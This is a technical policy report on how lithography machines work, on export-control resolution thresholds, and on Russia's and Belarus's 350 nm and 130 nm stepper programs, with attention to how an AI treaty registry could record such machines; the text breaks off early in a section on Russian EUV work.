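# Lithography machines built in Russia and other states outside the main supplier countries, and how an AI treaty registry could record them

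## How lithography machines work and what a treaty registry would record

A lithography machine prints the pattern of an electronic circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Chipmakers build every modern processor from layers printed this way, and the fineness of the print limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Nearly all the machines are sold by three companies, ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan. A few other states are trying to build their own. Apart from China's, the best-documented effort is Russia's, in partnership with Belarus. Russia has a machine on sale for 350-nanometre (nm) chips, a technology of the 1990s, and a 130 nm prototype that passed acceptance in August 2026.

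Such programs matter to AI governance because plans for an international AI agreement depend on knowing where the chips that train large models come from. A treaty registry of lithography machines would help by listing each machine and its capabilities, location and owner.

### From mask to wafer

Printing one layer takes several steps, and the lithography machine performs only the alignment and exposure. In the order given in Chris Mack's field guide to lithography, a factory prepares the wafer's surface, spins a thin film of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) over it, bakes the film, aligns the wafer and exposes the film, bakes it again, and develops it, which washes away part of the film. The remaining film acts as a stencil while the factory transfers the pattern into the material underneath, usually by etching. The factory then starts again with the next layer.

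ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine that exposes the wafer as essentially a projector. Light from a lamp or laser passes through an illuminator, which shapes the beam, and then through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. Masks for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nm, are typically fused silica with the pattern in chrome, according to MKS's *Deep UV Photolithography*. A large lens shrinks the image and focuses it on one small field of the wafer. The stage, a moving table under the wafer, then shifts the wafer to the next field, and the machine prints another copy.

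A stepper exposes one whole field at a time. A scanner sweeps a slit of light across the field while the mask and wafer move together, so its lens needs to be near-perfect only over the slit. The Russian 350 nm and 130 nm machines are steppers.

Before each exposure, the machine has to find marks that earlier layers left on the wafer and line the new image up with them. This is difficult because repeated pulses of light warm the optics and distort the image. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* measures these changes in millikelvins and nanometres, still enough to spoil a chip, and in ASML's machines thousands of small actuators move the lens elements to compensate.

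Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb this light, so the machines cannot use lenses. They use mirrors in a vacuum chamber instead, each coated with more than 100 layers.

### The resolution formula

The smallest feature that a projection machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

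The wavelength is that of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of that light the lens collects. A higher NA allows finer detail. The factor k1 covers everything else, including how the illuminator lights the mask, the chemistry of the resist, and the software that pre-distorts the mask pattern so that it prints correctly. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but it cannot physically go below 0.25.

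With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture (NA) cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine using 193 nm light cannot print features below 48 nm, whatever its lens. ASML introduced immersion lithography in 2003, which puts a layer of water in the gap, and its lenses now reach an NA of 1.35. This lowers the physical limit on feature size to 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

Export-control law uses the same formula to decide which machines need a licence, but regulators choose the constant. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export controls, set it at 0.25 in the rule it published in the Federal Register (2024) that December. BIS calls the result the "Minimum Resolvable Feature size" and uses a threshold of 45 nm. An earlier list of the European Union (2022) used the same threshold but a constant of 0.35. The choice of constant determined whether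 the best DUV machines in the world were controlled.

| Light and lens | Smallest feature, constant 0.25 | Smallest feature, constant 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 248 nm, dry, NA at its ceiling of 1 | 62 nm | 87 nm |
| 193 nm, dry, NA at its ceiling of 1 | 48 nm | 68 nm |
| 193 nm, immersion, NA 1.35 | 36 nm | 50 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV), NA 0.33 | 10 nm | 14 nm |
| 13.5 nm (EUV), NA 0.55 | 6 nm | 9 nm |

With a constant of 0.35, an immersion scanner has a calculated resolution of 50 nm and falls outside the 45 nm control limit, but with 0.25 the same scanner's figure is 36 nm and it needs a licence. The 2022 European text is out of date. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*, a new list, Commission Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, applies from 20 November 2026. Anyone who needs the European constant should take it from that list's annex. It is safer for a registry to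 record wavelength and NA, which are properties of the machine, and to give a resolution figure only together with the constant used to calculate it.

The 45 nm line would also leave a gap in a registry. No dry machine using light of 193 nm or longer can reach 45 nm at a constant of 0.25, so steppers rated for 350 nm or 130 nm chips fall far outside it. The American rule also lists every stepper or scanner for wafer processing with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, regardless of how well it works. A treaty that copied this text would leave out the Russian machines that exist as products, but could include a crude EUV or X-ray tool in a laboratory. A lower tier in American law, entry 3B991, covers equipment that prints patterns smaller than 2.5 micrometres. It would include both steppers, along with a great deal of old equipment that an AI registry doesn't need to count.

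### Why resolution alone is not enough

The 36 nm limit applies to a single exposure. Chipmakers get past it with multi-patterning, which splits a dense layer into two or more sparser patterns and prints the lines of one in the gaps of another. Two interleaved patterns, both printed at the limit of 193 nm immersion lithography, can produce lines and gaps of about 18 nm each.

The result then depends on overlay, the error in placing one printed pattern on top of another. If the second set of lines lands 2.4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 15.6 and 20.4 nm, which a good process may tolerate. An error of 10 nm makes them alternate between 8 and 28 nm, and the circuit is likely to fail. A machine with a fine lens but poor overlay is therefore limited to patterns it can print in one pass.

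BIS therefore grades DUV machines by overlay once they pass the 45 nm test. The Federal Register rule puts machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less in its stricter entry and those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm in a lighter one, on the ground that the second group has legitimate uses in older kinds of chip. The measure is "dedicated chuck overlay", the error when the same machine printed both layers. Error between two different machines is usually larger, so an entry labelled only "overlay" can make a machine look better or worse than it is by several nanometres. Overlay also depends on other equipment. The same rule controls separate instruments that measure the wafer's shape before exposure, or the overlay after it, and feed corrections back. A factory that buys such instruments can improve the overlay of a machine already on the list.

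Throughput, the number of wafers exposed per hour, separates a factory tool from a demonstration. The first prototype EUV machine, in 2006, had far better resolution than the DUV scanners then in factories, but it needed 23 hours to expose one wafer. Running nonstop for a year, it would have made about 380 exposures. That is too few to matter as a source of chips, since a chip needing 20 EUV layers would have limited it to 19 finished wafers.

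Throughput figures need to be accompanied by the wafer size and the dose, which is the light energy the resist needs per unit of area. The Russian 350 nm machine takes 200 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so 100 of the smaller wafers an hour equal about 44 of the larger ones in area. A maker can also make a machine look faster by assuming a very sensitive resist. BIS sets no threshold for throughput, but it controls parts designed to raise the hourly output of a listed machine by more than 1%. A registry has the same reason to make upgrades reportable.

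### The machines behind AI chips

ASML, Nikon and Canon dominate the world market for lithography machines, according to TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Completed the Manufacturing of a Lithography Machine* (2024). The field is narrower for AI chips because only ASML sells EUV machines.

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for measuring AI computing power, is made by the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC on a process in its 5 nm family, which uses EUV scanners to print the finest layers. Nvidia's later accelerators use the same family or finer ones. The older A100 was made on TSMC's 7 nm process, which 193 nm immersion scanners can handle with multi-patterning. The newest EUV machines, with an NA of 0.55, are meant for logic chips from the 2 nm node onward. These node names are labels that no longer match any measured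 dimension, so they can't be compared directly with the figures in the table above.

The machines that matter most are therefore EUV scanners and immersion DUV scanners with tight overlay. The Russian steppers are neither. According to heise's *Chip production*, the 350 nm machine could not make competitive processors even for phones or notebooks, and would probably be used for microcontrollers and sensors. Whether a large number of such machines could still provide significant computing power depends on chip design and electricity as much as on lithography.

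### What treaty proposals would track

The most detailed draft treaty of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and monitor those above 10^22. Because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, the coalition would verify compliance by locating existing chips, tracking new production and inspecting how owners use them. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

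Chipmaking equipment matters to this plan in two ways. The coalition would put export controls on AI chips and on the inputs to chip manufacturing. The tracking of new chips also relies, as Scher and colleagues write, on a concentrated supply chain. If only a few factories can make an AI chip, inspectors can be posted at each one. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely supply-chain bottlenecks are to loosen. A working domestic lithography program is one way that could happen.

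*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country hosting advanced chip manufacturing negotiate an agreement and create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The signatories would deny high-end hardware to states that stay out, and the chips would report their computation to the agency. A state's lithography machines would affect whether it takes part in the negotiations, since somebody has to decide which countries have "advanced chip manufacturing capability". A list of machines with their resolution, overlay and throughput is better evidence for that decision than a ministry's announcement of a process node.

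There is a fair case against listing machines. If inspectors can count the chips, counting the tools as well adds cost and intrudes on an industry that mostly serves cars, power equipment and telecommunications. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information. The case for listing machines is that they are slow to build and, because of their size, harder to smuggle than chips. A capable new machine therefore gives warning, perhaps years of it, before the first uncounted chip is made. This argument is strong for EUV and immersion scanners but much weaker for a 350 nm stepper, whose entry would mainly show how fast a program is improving.

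A registry would also need its own way to keep definitions current. Many of the technical terms in export-control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, including Russia, that agrees common lists of military and dual-use goods by consensus. According to the National Law Review, a European Commission white paper of January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked new Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies. The EU has since added its own entries outside the consensus. If a treaty relied on Wassenaar's definitions, any member, including Russia, could block updates to them.

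### Machines without a supplier's record

When ASML sells a scanner abroad, the sale involves a contract, an installation and usually an export licence, followed by years of service visits and spare parts, all of which leave records. ASML's optics come from the German company ZEISS, which can confirm how many lenses it supplied. Under the American rule, a software key that renews the licence on a controlled machine needs the same authorisation as the machine itself, so renewals leave records too. An inspector who doubts a state's declaration can check it against documents that the state did not write.

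These records are incomplete. According to heise, Dutch media reported that Russian chipmakers had imported obsolete ASML systems from China. A maker can lose track of a second-hand machine, though it still knows that the machine was built.

There may be no outside documents about a machine built at home. Export controls don't apply to it because it never crosses a border. The builder, the customer and the ministry that pays may all answer to one government, which may have military reasons to keep the machine secret. Heise names the armed forces as a conceivable customer for the Russian machines. The companies behind the 350 nm stepper published little about it beyond a reference to a solid-state laser. This does not establish the wavelength, which is the first number a registry entry needs.

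Russia and Belarus are the main case because they have published more than other states, whose efforts are smaller. The Netherlands and Japan are the supplier states, and recording their machines is easier because it involves reconciling company books. China's program is much larger and needs separate treatment, so it is used here only for comparison.

All the domestic programs first need a baseline, an agreed initial account of what a state has, against which the parties measure later changes. It serves the same purpose as the first declarations that states make under other arms-control treaties, and a mistake in it is hard to correct. Suppose a state has six steppers, declares four, and then truthfully reports no change each year. In the fifth year, inspectors find an undeclared machine. It may be new, built in breach of the treaty, or it may be one of the two that the state originally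 left out, through carelessness or by design. Inspectors could quickly tell which if they had a supplier's serial numbers and delivery dates. Without those records, they have only the machine itself, the memories of the people who built it, and whatever the state chooses to show them.

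## The Russian and Belarusian steppers for 350 nm and 130 nm chips

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), in the microelectronics district of Moscow, leads both Russian stepper projects and sells the machines. Planar, a maker of optical equipment in Minsk, builds much of the hardware. The work began in 2021, when ZNTC won tenders from Russia's Ministry of Industry and Trade, which pays for it. By November 2026 ZNTC had sold its first 350 nm machines and was testing a 130 nm prototype.

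### The 350 nm machine

ZNTC finished developing the 350 nm machine, the Progress STP-350, in the spring of 2025. ZNTC's director, Anatoly Kovalev, listed its improvements over earlier equipment in www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd*. The STP-350 exposes a field of 22 × 22 mm instead of 3.2 × 3.2 mm, and takes wafers up to 200 mm across instead of 150 mm. The larger field matters more. If we ignore the edges, a 200 mm wafer needs about 65 exposures with the new field, compared with about 3,000 with the old one, and a chip wider than 3.2 mm didn't fit in the old field.

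ZNTC chose a solid-state laser as the light source. Steppers of this class normally use a mercury lamp and isolate its 365 nm line (the i-line). Kovalev says the laser is more powerful, lasts longer and has a narrower spectrum. A narrow spectrum makes the lens easier to design, because glass bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount. Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* reports that ASML has used only mercury lamps and gas lasers since the late 1990s.

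Reports differ on the stepper's wavelength. vpk.name's *Российский 350-нм фотолитограф оценили в 500 млн рублей*, which reprints an account of ZNTC's commercial offer, gives 354.7 nm near the top and 365 nm further down. *Санкции Запада дали трещину. В России пойдут в серию суверенные лазеры* (2024), from the technology news site CNews, also gives 365 nm. The lower figure is more plausible for a laser, because one of the most common solid-state lasers emits at 1,064 nm, and tripling its frequency gives 354.7 nm. The 365 nm figure may just be the usual one for this class of stepper. The difference changes the calculated resolution by only 3%, and an inspector with a spectrometer could measure the wavelength in minutes.

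According to the offer, the machine exposes 43 wafers an hour at 200 mm, or 63 at 150 mm. The 43 wafers have the same total area as about 19 wafers of 300 mm. Nikon rates its NSR-SF155, a current i-line stepper, at 200 or more wafers of 300 mm an hour, roughly ten times the area. The published Russian figures omit the exposure dose, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

At the end of 2025, ZNTC asked 392 million roubles (roughly $5 million) for the machine, before value-added tax. The price includes delivery, installation and training. A two-year extended warranty adds 58 million and a further five years add 111 million, which is why some reports give a total of 561 million. The buyer pays half in advance and waits 18 months. ZNTC keeps the advance if the buyer cancels, and charges the full price if the buyer refuses a finished machine. These terms make an order a serious commitment,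 and an inspector can use the date of the advance to estimate when the machine will arrive.

Equivalent foreign equipment costs 40–60% more, according to CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026). But Alexander Timoshenko, head of the company Troichnye Tekhnologii, told CNews that the machine's price was far too high by world standards for its specification, though probably justified for a country under sanctions that wants its own expertise.

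www1.ru (2025) reported that ZNTC signed its first supply contract in September 2025. CNews expects the first serial machine to reach a customer in December 2026, although reports conflict about which customer. Demand is also uncertain because, according to Tom's Hardware, the Russian chipmakers Mikron and Angstrem work at 250 to 90 nm, finer than this machine can print.

### Estimating the lenses

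Press accounts of the two steppers give no numerical aperture (NA) and no overlay, though ZNTC's and Planar's own documents may. The NA can be estimated by turning the resolution formula around:

NA = k1 × wavelength / smallest feature

The value of k1 has to be estimated from comparable machines. Nikon's *NSR-2205iL1 5x Reduction i-line Stepper* prints 350 nm features with 365 nm light and an NA of 0.45, so its k1 is 0.43. Canon lists the same resolution for its FPA-5550iZ2, which has an adjustable NA of 0.45 to 0.57, so its k1 is at most 0.55. These values give the Russian machine an NA between 0.44 and 0.57, whichever wavelength is right. Its lens is probably ordinary for its class. Fraunhofer ENAS's *UV Projection Lithography (Stepper Lithography)* describes an older Nikon stepper, in use at that German research institute, with the same 350 nm resolution and 22 × 22 mm field.

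The range is wider for the 130 nm machine, which uses 193 nm light. Nikon's i-line steppers work at a k1 of 0.43 to 0.48, and its 248 nm scanner, which prints 110 nm features with an NA of 0.82, reaches 0.36. At k1 values from 0.36 to 0.48, the Russian lens would need an NA between 0.54 and 0.71. The upper part of that range is more likely, because a stepper's lens must stay sharp over the whole field and a first prototype is unlikely to match the k1 of a mature Nikon scanner. With 248 nm light, the same calculation gives an NA of 0.69 to 0.91. A 193 nm laser lets the builders reach 130 nm with a lens that is much easier to make, which may be why they chose the harder laser.

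The calculation also casts doubt on CNews's 2024 statement that the new laser would turn the 350 nm machine into a 130 nm one. If the lens kept an NA of 0.45, the factory would need a k1 of 0.30, well below what any of the comparison machines needs. A lens designed for 355 nm light wouldn't focus properly at 193 nm in any case. Converting an STP-350 would therefore mean replacing the lens as well as the laser, and an inspector should be able to see that change.

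Overlay can't be estimated the same way, because it depends on the stage and the alignment sensors. Chipmakers have traditionally allowed an overlay error of about a third of the smallest feature, or about 40 nm for a 130 nm process. Among current commercial machines, Nikon's i-line stepper achieves 25 nm, and Canon claims 4 nm for the dry 193 nm scanner described in *Canon возвращается в большую игру. Компания представила первый за 24 года ArF-литограф* (2026). If the Russian prototype only meets the traditional allowance, multi-patterning on it would gain very little.

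| | Progress STP-350 | 130 nm prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 354.7 nm (some reports: 365 nm) | 193 nm; the contract also names 248 nm |
| NA, estimated | 0.44–0.57 | 0.54–0.71 at 193 nm |
| Resolution at a constant of 0.25, estimated | 155–205 nm | 68–89 nm |
| Overlay | no figure in press accounts | no figure in press accounts |
| Largest wafer | 200 mm | 200 mm |
| Wafers per hour | 43 (200 mm) or 63 (150 mm) | 100–140 promised, wafer size not stated |
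| Price | 392 million roubles | about $6 million promised |
| Status, November 2026 | first serial delivery due in December | prototype in testing |

### What the ministry accepted in August 2026

The ministry and ZNTC signed the contract for the 130 nm machine on 2 December 2021. According to CNews' *Производитель первого российского литографа оштрафован на сотню миллионов за срыв сроков* (2026), it requires a projection machine with light sources at 193 and 248 nm, and runs until 31 December 2026. ZNTC was supposed to give notice by 11 March 2026 that the third stage of the work was ready, and to complete that stage by 31 March. It gave notice on 10 July, and the parties signed the acceptance certificate on 7 August, a little over four months late.

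That certificate covers a stage of the contract, not whether the machine meets its specification. According to CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов*, the work in that stage included two prototype 193 nm excimer lasers (gas lasers that emit pulses of ultraviolet light), masks, test structures and a bench for measuring the lenses. According to the certificate, ZNTC had also worked out basic manufacturing processes on the machine, but Kovalev told CNews that preliminary tests and setting up the basic process still lay ahead. He may have meant a complete process, while the certificate refers to single steps. The published extracts contain no measured line width, overlay or hourly output, so they don't show how well the prototype prints.

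Officials have described the testing differently. On 28 September the industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said in РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026) that the lasers had passed through testing and that acceptance tests of the lithography machine would start in the autumn and finish by the end of the year. The first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, described a prototype for mass-producing many kinds of chip, according to Life.ru's *Россия и Белоруссия создали первый литограф на 130 нанометров*. A registry entry based on Manturov's speech would overstate the machine's readiness. Until the acceptance tests are complete, the accurate entry is "prototype, performance not verified".

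According to the November report, the contract documents call for a prototype laser to be set up at the site of NM-Tech, a chipmaker in Zelenograd, and for the stepper to be set up at ZNTC's own premises. An inspector who visited only one site might find an incomplete machine and draw the wrong conclusion.

### What it cost and who did the work

Reports give two values for the project, 5.55 and 5.7 billion roubles, both around $70 million. CNews' account of the ministry's penalty claim gives 5.55 billion as the contract price. Other reports give 5.7 billion as the amount the ministry allocated. That figure dates back at least to the tender, when russianelectronics.ru wrote that the ministry had set aside 5.7 billion for equipment to make 130–65 nm chips and that ZNTC was the only bidder. The most likely explanation is that 5.7 billion was the ceiling in the tender and 5.55 billion the price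 agreed, a reduction of under 3%. No document confirms this, so a registry should enter 5.55 billion as the contract price and keep the other figure in a note.

The third stage took 2.46 billion of it. CNews published a partial breakdown from the contract papers:

| Item | Million roubles | Share of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planar: developing the machine | 149.6 | 6% |
| Planar: mechanical assemblies | 195 | 8% |
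| Planar: parts and set-up of the prototype | over 100 | 4% or more |
| Lassard: lasers | 500 | 20% |
| Materials and components | 912.9 | 37% |
| Pay | 95.1 | 4% |

CNews puts the payments to Planar and Lassard together at slightly more than 1 billion. Planar must then have received about 500 million, which is about as much as Lassard received and a fifth of the stage's total. About 450 million remains unexplained and may include overheads.

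Planar was more important than its share of the money suggests. According to the papers, it developed the machine, made the mechanical assemblies and set up the prototype. Kovalev, however, says ZNTC developed the system as a whole, designed the test benches, calculated the lenses and modelled the manufacturing process. Both accounts can be true if ZNTC specified the machine and Planar turned the specification into hardware. ZNTC's wage bill for the stage was smaller than Planar's fee for development alone, which fits this reading, although a fee also covers overheads and profit.

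Roman Tinyaev of the consultancy Strategy Partners says that Planar holds the main expertise in related equipment, with an engineering school that survived from Soviet times, while Russia orders, integrates and pays (Dexter, 2026, *Чипы без ASML*). *Оптико-механическое оборудование для бездефектного изготовления фотошаблонов* (Аваков, Дрогун and colleagues, 2016) provides older evidence for this. It describes mask-making equipment for 350 nm chips that KBTEM-OMO, a Minsk design bureau linked to Planar, already had in production by 2016.

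Much of the ability to build more of these steppers is in Minsk, so "Russian" is a convenient but incomplete label. If Russia joined a treaty and Belarus did not, inspectors in Zelenograd could count finished machines but would see little of the work that produces them.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

According to the acceptance certificate, the machine reaches its resolution with equipment "of own development", including the light source, and with domestic materials. Alikhanov says that only Russia, the United States and Japan make lasers of this class. The claim of independence is strongest for the laser. Lassard, a small company founded in 2015, had prototypes ready by September 2024, and the contract papers value the two lasers from the third stage at 49 million and 46 million roubles.

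However, CNews reported in November 2026 that the ministry had demanded a penalty of 138.97 million roubles from ZNTC, about 5.6% of the third stage's price, because that stage was late. Kovalev blamed foreign suppliers, who had applied sanctions to ZNTC after the European Union listed the company. He said the project as a whole would still finish on time.

The dates fit his explanation. Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions* records the EU listing on 24 February 2025, 13 months before the stage was due, so the listing could have interrupted orders already under way. But a contractor facing a fine has a good reason to blame someone else, and Russian chip projects ran late before the sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The design company Elvis finished a stage of a processor contract 1,204 days late (www1.ru, 2026), and the Kurchatov Institute was 1,381 days late with another (www1.ru,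 *Intel replacement failed?*, 2026). Both had missed their deadlines by the end of 2020, and both delays were much longer than ZNTC's four months.

Kovalev's statement acknowledged that the project needed foreign suppliers but didn't specify which parts they were to deliver. Materials and components were the largest item in the stage, at 912.9 million roubles, but the published breakdown doesn't divide that sum by country. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* also doubts a blogger's claim that every component is Russian. When ZNTC sold its first 350 nm machine, it spoke of moving on to "fully localized" machines for 90 nm, which implies that the existing machines are not fully localized.

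Optics are a likely weak point. In CNews' *В 2026 году Россия начнет работать над следующим поколением литографа* (2026), a chipmaker says that Russia doesn't know how to process the quartz needed for lithography lenses. In 2025 the ministry cancelled a tender for single-crystal calcium fluoride, a material for the optics of ultraviolet lasers. According to www1.ru's *Russia Curtailed Key Developments for Sovereign Processors* (2025), market participants blamed a shortage of money, but Timoshenko thought the state was more likely revising its approach, perhaps to buy ready-made technology through third countries. In Kovalev's account, ZNTC calculated the lenses, but he doesn't say who made the glass or who polished it.

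A factory also needs an instrument that measures printed lines, because it can't tune a stepper without one. In July 2026 the ministry gave ZNTC 2.37 billion roubles to develop an electron microscope for this purpose, according to CNews' *Разработчик российского литографа создаст суверенный электронный микроскоп на замену Hitachi* (2026). The microscope is meant to replace two Hitachi models that sanctions have blocked and that have no direct Russian equivalent. The work runs until June 2030. One equipment maker told CNews that Russian components for such a microscope don't exist either and that ZNTC would have to develop them almost from scratch. ZNTC has also begun work on the machines that coat and develop the photoresist for DUV lithography, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*.

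Russia and Belarus can design and assemble a stepper without the three established suppliers, and they have their own excimer laser. The evidence doesn't show that they could keep building steppers if all foreign parts and instruments stopped arriving. For a treaty, this means some outside records probably exist at companies that sold components, even though no outside company sold the machine.

### Serial contracts in 2027, production use in 2029

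ZNTC plans to sign contracts in 2027 for serial 130 nm machines. Tom's Hardware expects one to process commercial wafers in 2029 at the earliest; heise had earlier supposed 2027 or 2028. The gap between ZNTC's date and the Tom's Hardware estimate is smaller than it seems, because ZNTC's date is for signing contracts rather than making chips.

According to Tom's Hardware, ZNTC still has to finalise the design and prove the machine's imaging, overlay, reliability and throughput, which should take well over a year. It can then build machines for chipmakers, who will spend months or years measuring them and fitting them into a production line. Russia's existing 130 nm processes rely on ASML equipment, and nobody has yet shown that the new stepper can perform the same steps.

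The 350 nm machine provides a check on this estimate. If its December 2026 delivery date holds, it will have taken about 21 months to go from the end of development to first serial delivery. If the 130 nm project ends on schedule in December 2026 and follows the same pace, the first serial machine would arrive around September 2028. Even a few months of qualification would push that into 2029. Contracts signed in 2027 with the same 18-month lead time would bring deliveries between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The outside estimate is therefore consistent with ZNTC's plan and, if anything, leaves little room for delays.

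CNews wrote in August that ZNTC would sign contracts in 2027, but wrote in September and November that serial deliveries would begin in 2027. To deliver in 2027, ZNTC would have to start building before the tests are over or finish much faster than it did with the simpler machine.

The first series will probably be small. Alexander Mikhailov of Strategy Partners expects "several" machines at first, and Konstantin Lapotko of the SNDGLOBAL holding puts Russian demand at 15 to 25 by 2030–2032. Laser supply could also limit production. Each stepper needs one laser, not counting spares, and the deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, said in 2024 that Lassard would build at least five a year after 2026. The price may also exceed the $6 million that ZNTC promised. The contract papers list the prototype at 542.2 million roubles without its laser, and Tom's Hardware converts the total with a laser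 to $7.3 million. A prototype normally costs more than a serial machine, so the serial machines could still meet the promised price.

### The 90 nm and 65 nm plans

Officials have talked about machines for 90 and 65 nm since at least 2024. Most of the traceable money so far has gone to supporting equipment.

Dexter lists seven tools under development with Planar for making masks, among them a pattern generator for 90–65 nm masks, instruments for checking patterns and coordinates, and a laser system for repairing defects. The ministry expects most of them in 2026 and the last in 2027. None of them prints wafers, so a registry entry for "65 nm lithography equipment in development" based on a headline about this project would actually describe mask tools. Progress has also been slow. Аваков and colleagues reported in 2016 that the set of tools for 90 nm masks was fully developed, but ten years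 later one of CNews' industry sources still named 90 nm masks as a problem.

The 90 nm lithography machine is at an earlier stage. Shpak announced on 20 March 2026 that work would begin that year and that a tender would choose the contractor. Kovalev said at the time that ZNTC hadn't decided whether to bid. In late September Alikhanov said the specification was ready and the ministry was selecting a contractor. He called the machine a scanner. Unlike the existing steppers, it would have to keep a moving mask and wafer synchronised to within nanometres during exposure, so it would be a larger change than the move from 130 nm to 90 nm alone implies.

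Dmitry Pshichenko, an expert, told CNews that developing a full machine from scratch would take 5–10 years and hundreds of millions of dollars, or 2–4 years if the builders can adapt the 130 nm design. The resolution formula suggests that they could adapt only part of it. At the k1 of Nikon's 248 nm scanner, printing 90 nm features with 193 nm light requires an NA of at least 0.78, compared with an estimated 0.54–0.71 for the current prototype. The new machine would need a new lens, as well as moving stages for scanning. If work starts in 2027, a prototype would therefore be ready in the early 2030s, unless the work goes unusually well.

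Alexei Boiko, who writes the RUSmicro channel on Telegram, suggests using the 130 nm stepper for 90 nm chips by exposing critical layers twice. This could work for some layers if the overlay is good enough, so declarations should include the overlay figure above all. The second exposure would also halve the output for those layers.

There is no sign of a funded lithography machine for 65 nm. At the same k1, the formula gives a required NA of 1.08, which is impossible with air under the lens. The builders would have to reduce k1 below that of Nikon's scanner or adopt immersion. ASML made 65 nm chips possible with dry lenses of very high NA, but only after many generations of scanners.

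The wider state program aims to replace about 70% of imported chipmaking equipment and materials by 2030, with more than 240 billion roubles of public money, and to put 122 Russian machines of all kinds into factories by 2030–2032. In September 2025 it emerged that projects were behind schedule because the technology wasn't ready, staff were scarce and companies were overloaded, according to CNews' *Опытный образец электронного микроскопа на замену Hitachi для проверки кремниевых пластин* (2026). MNTC MIET, a participating research centre, said that the start of several projects had moved from 2025 to 2026, and suggested pausing work on equipment for 300 mm wafers. Experts warned that a one-year delay in a complex project could grow to between two and four years.

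### How earlier target dates turned out

Officials have given dates for these machines that can be checked. The earliest appear in a CNews article reprinted by laser.nsc.ru, where Shpak expected production of 350 nm equipment from 2024 and of 130 nm equipment from 2026. In September 2024, www1.ru reported that Alikhanov had also given 2026 for 130 nm, but as the year such a machine would be created rather than enter production.

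| Target | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 350 nm equipment in production from 2024 | Missed. Development ended in spring 2025; first serial delivery due in December 2026 |
| 130 nm equipment in production from 2026 | Missed. ZNTC plans serial contracts for 2027 |
| A 130 nm machine created in 2026 | Met for a prototype; acceptance tests due to end in December |
| Excimer laser in tests during 2025 | Tests reported complete in September 2026; the start date is unclear |
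| Third stage of the 130 nm contract by 31 March 2026 | Missed by a little over four months |
| 130 nm development complete in November 2026, later the end of December | Open |
| Work on a 90 nm machine to begin in 2026 | Open; contractor not yet chosen in late September |
| At least five excimer lasers a year after 2026 | Open |

The prototypes have arrived within months of their scheduled dates, while serial machines have taken about two years longer than officials first said. Two machines are limited evidence for a general rule, but the ministry's contracts explain the pattern. They pay for a prototype and impose penalties for missed stages, while nothing comparable requires a customer to order a machine or a factory to adopt it. For the 350 nm stepper, an analyst would have been about right to treat the official year as the prototype's date and allow at least two more years for a serial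 machine to reach a customer.

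## Russia's extreme-ultraviolet, X-ray and electron-beam projects

Besides the two steppers, Russian institutes and companies are working on four other lithography machines. One would use EUV light at 11.2 nm, another would use X-rays from a synchrotron (a ring in which circulating electrons give off intense radiation), and two would write with electron beams. Only one, ZNTC's electron-beam machine for 150 nm patterns, exists as a complete device, though Russian news reports use the same word for all four.

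### The case for 11.2 nm light

The EUV proposal comes from Nikolai Chkhalo's group at the Institute for Physics of Microstructures (IPM RAS) in Nizhny Novgorod. In his preprint *New concept for the development of high-performance X-ray lithography* (2024), Chkhalo argues that Russia can't copy ASML's scanner, because one country is unlikely to match a machine that combines the best components from around the world, and because Russia's chip market is too small to pay for it. He bases this on experience of working with ASML and ZEISS from the mid-1990s to 2014. He proposes a cheaper scanner with the same 13 nm resolution and a lower output. He calls the technique X-ray lithography, an older name for EUV. Chkhalo also uses the preprint to argue for funding his own institute, so its estimates need checking.

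Chkhalo's main complaint about ASML's design is its use of tin. A 21.5 kW carbon-dioxide laser hits droplets of tin and turns them into a plasma, which emits light at 13.5 nm. Nearly a kilogram of tin enters the machine every day, and a film of it only nanometres thick would ruin a mirror. Hydrogen carries most of the tin away as a gas, but Chkhalo says the collector (the mirror that gathers light from the plasma) still needs changing about every two weeks. A grating on the collector diverts stray laser light, but it also helps lower the collector's reflectance to 41%. After these losses, the useful light leaving the source is about 1.2% of the laser's power.

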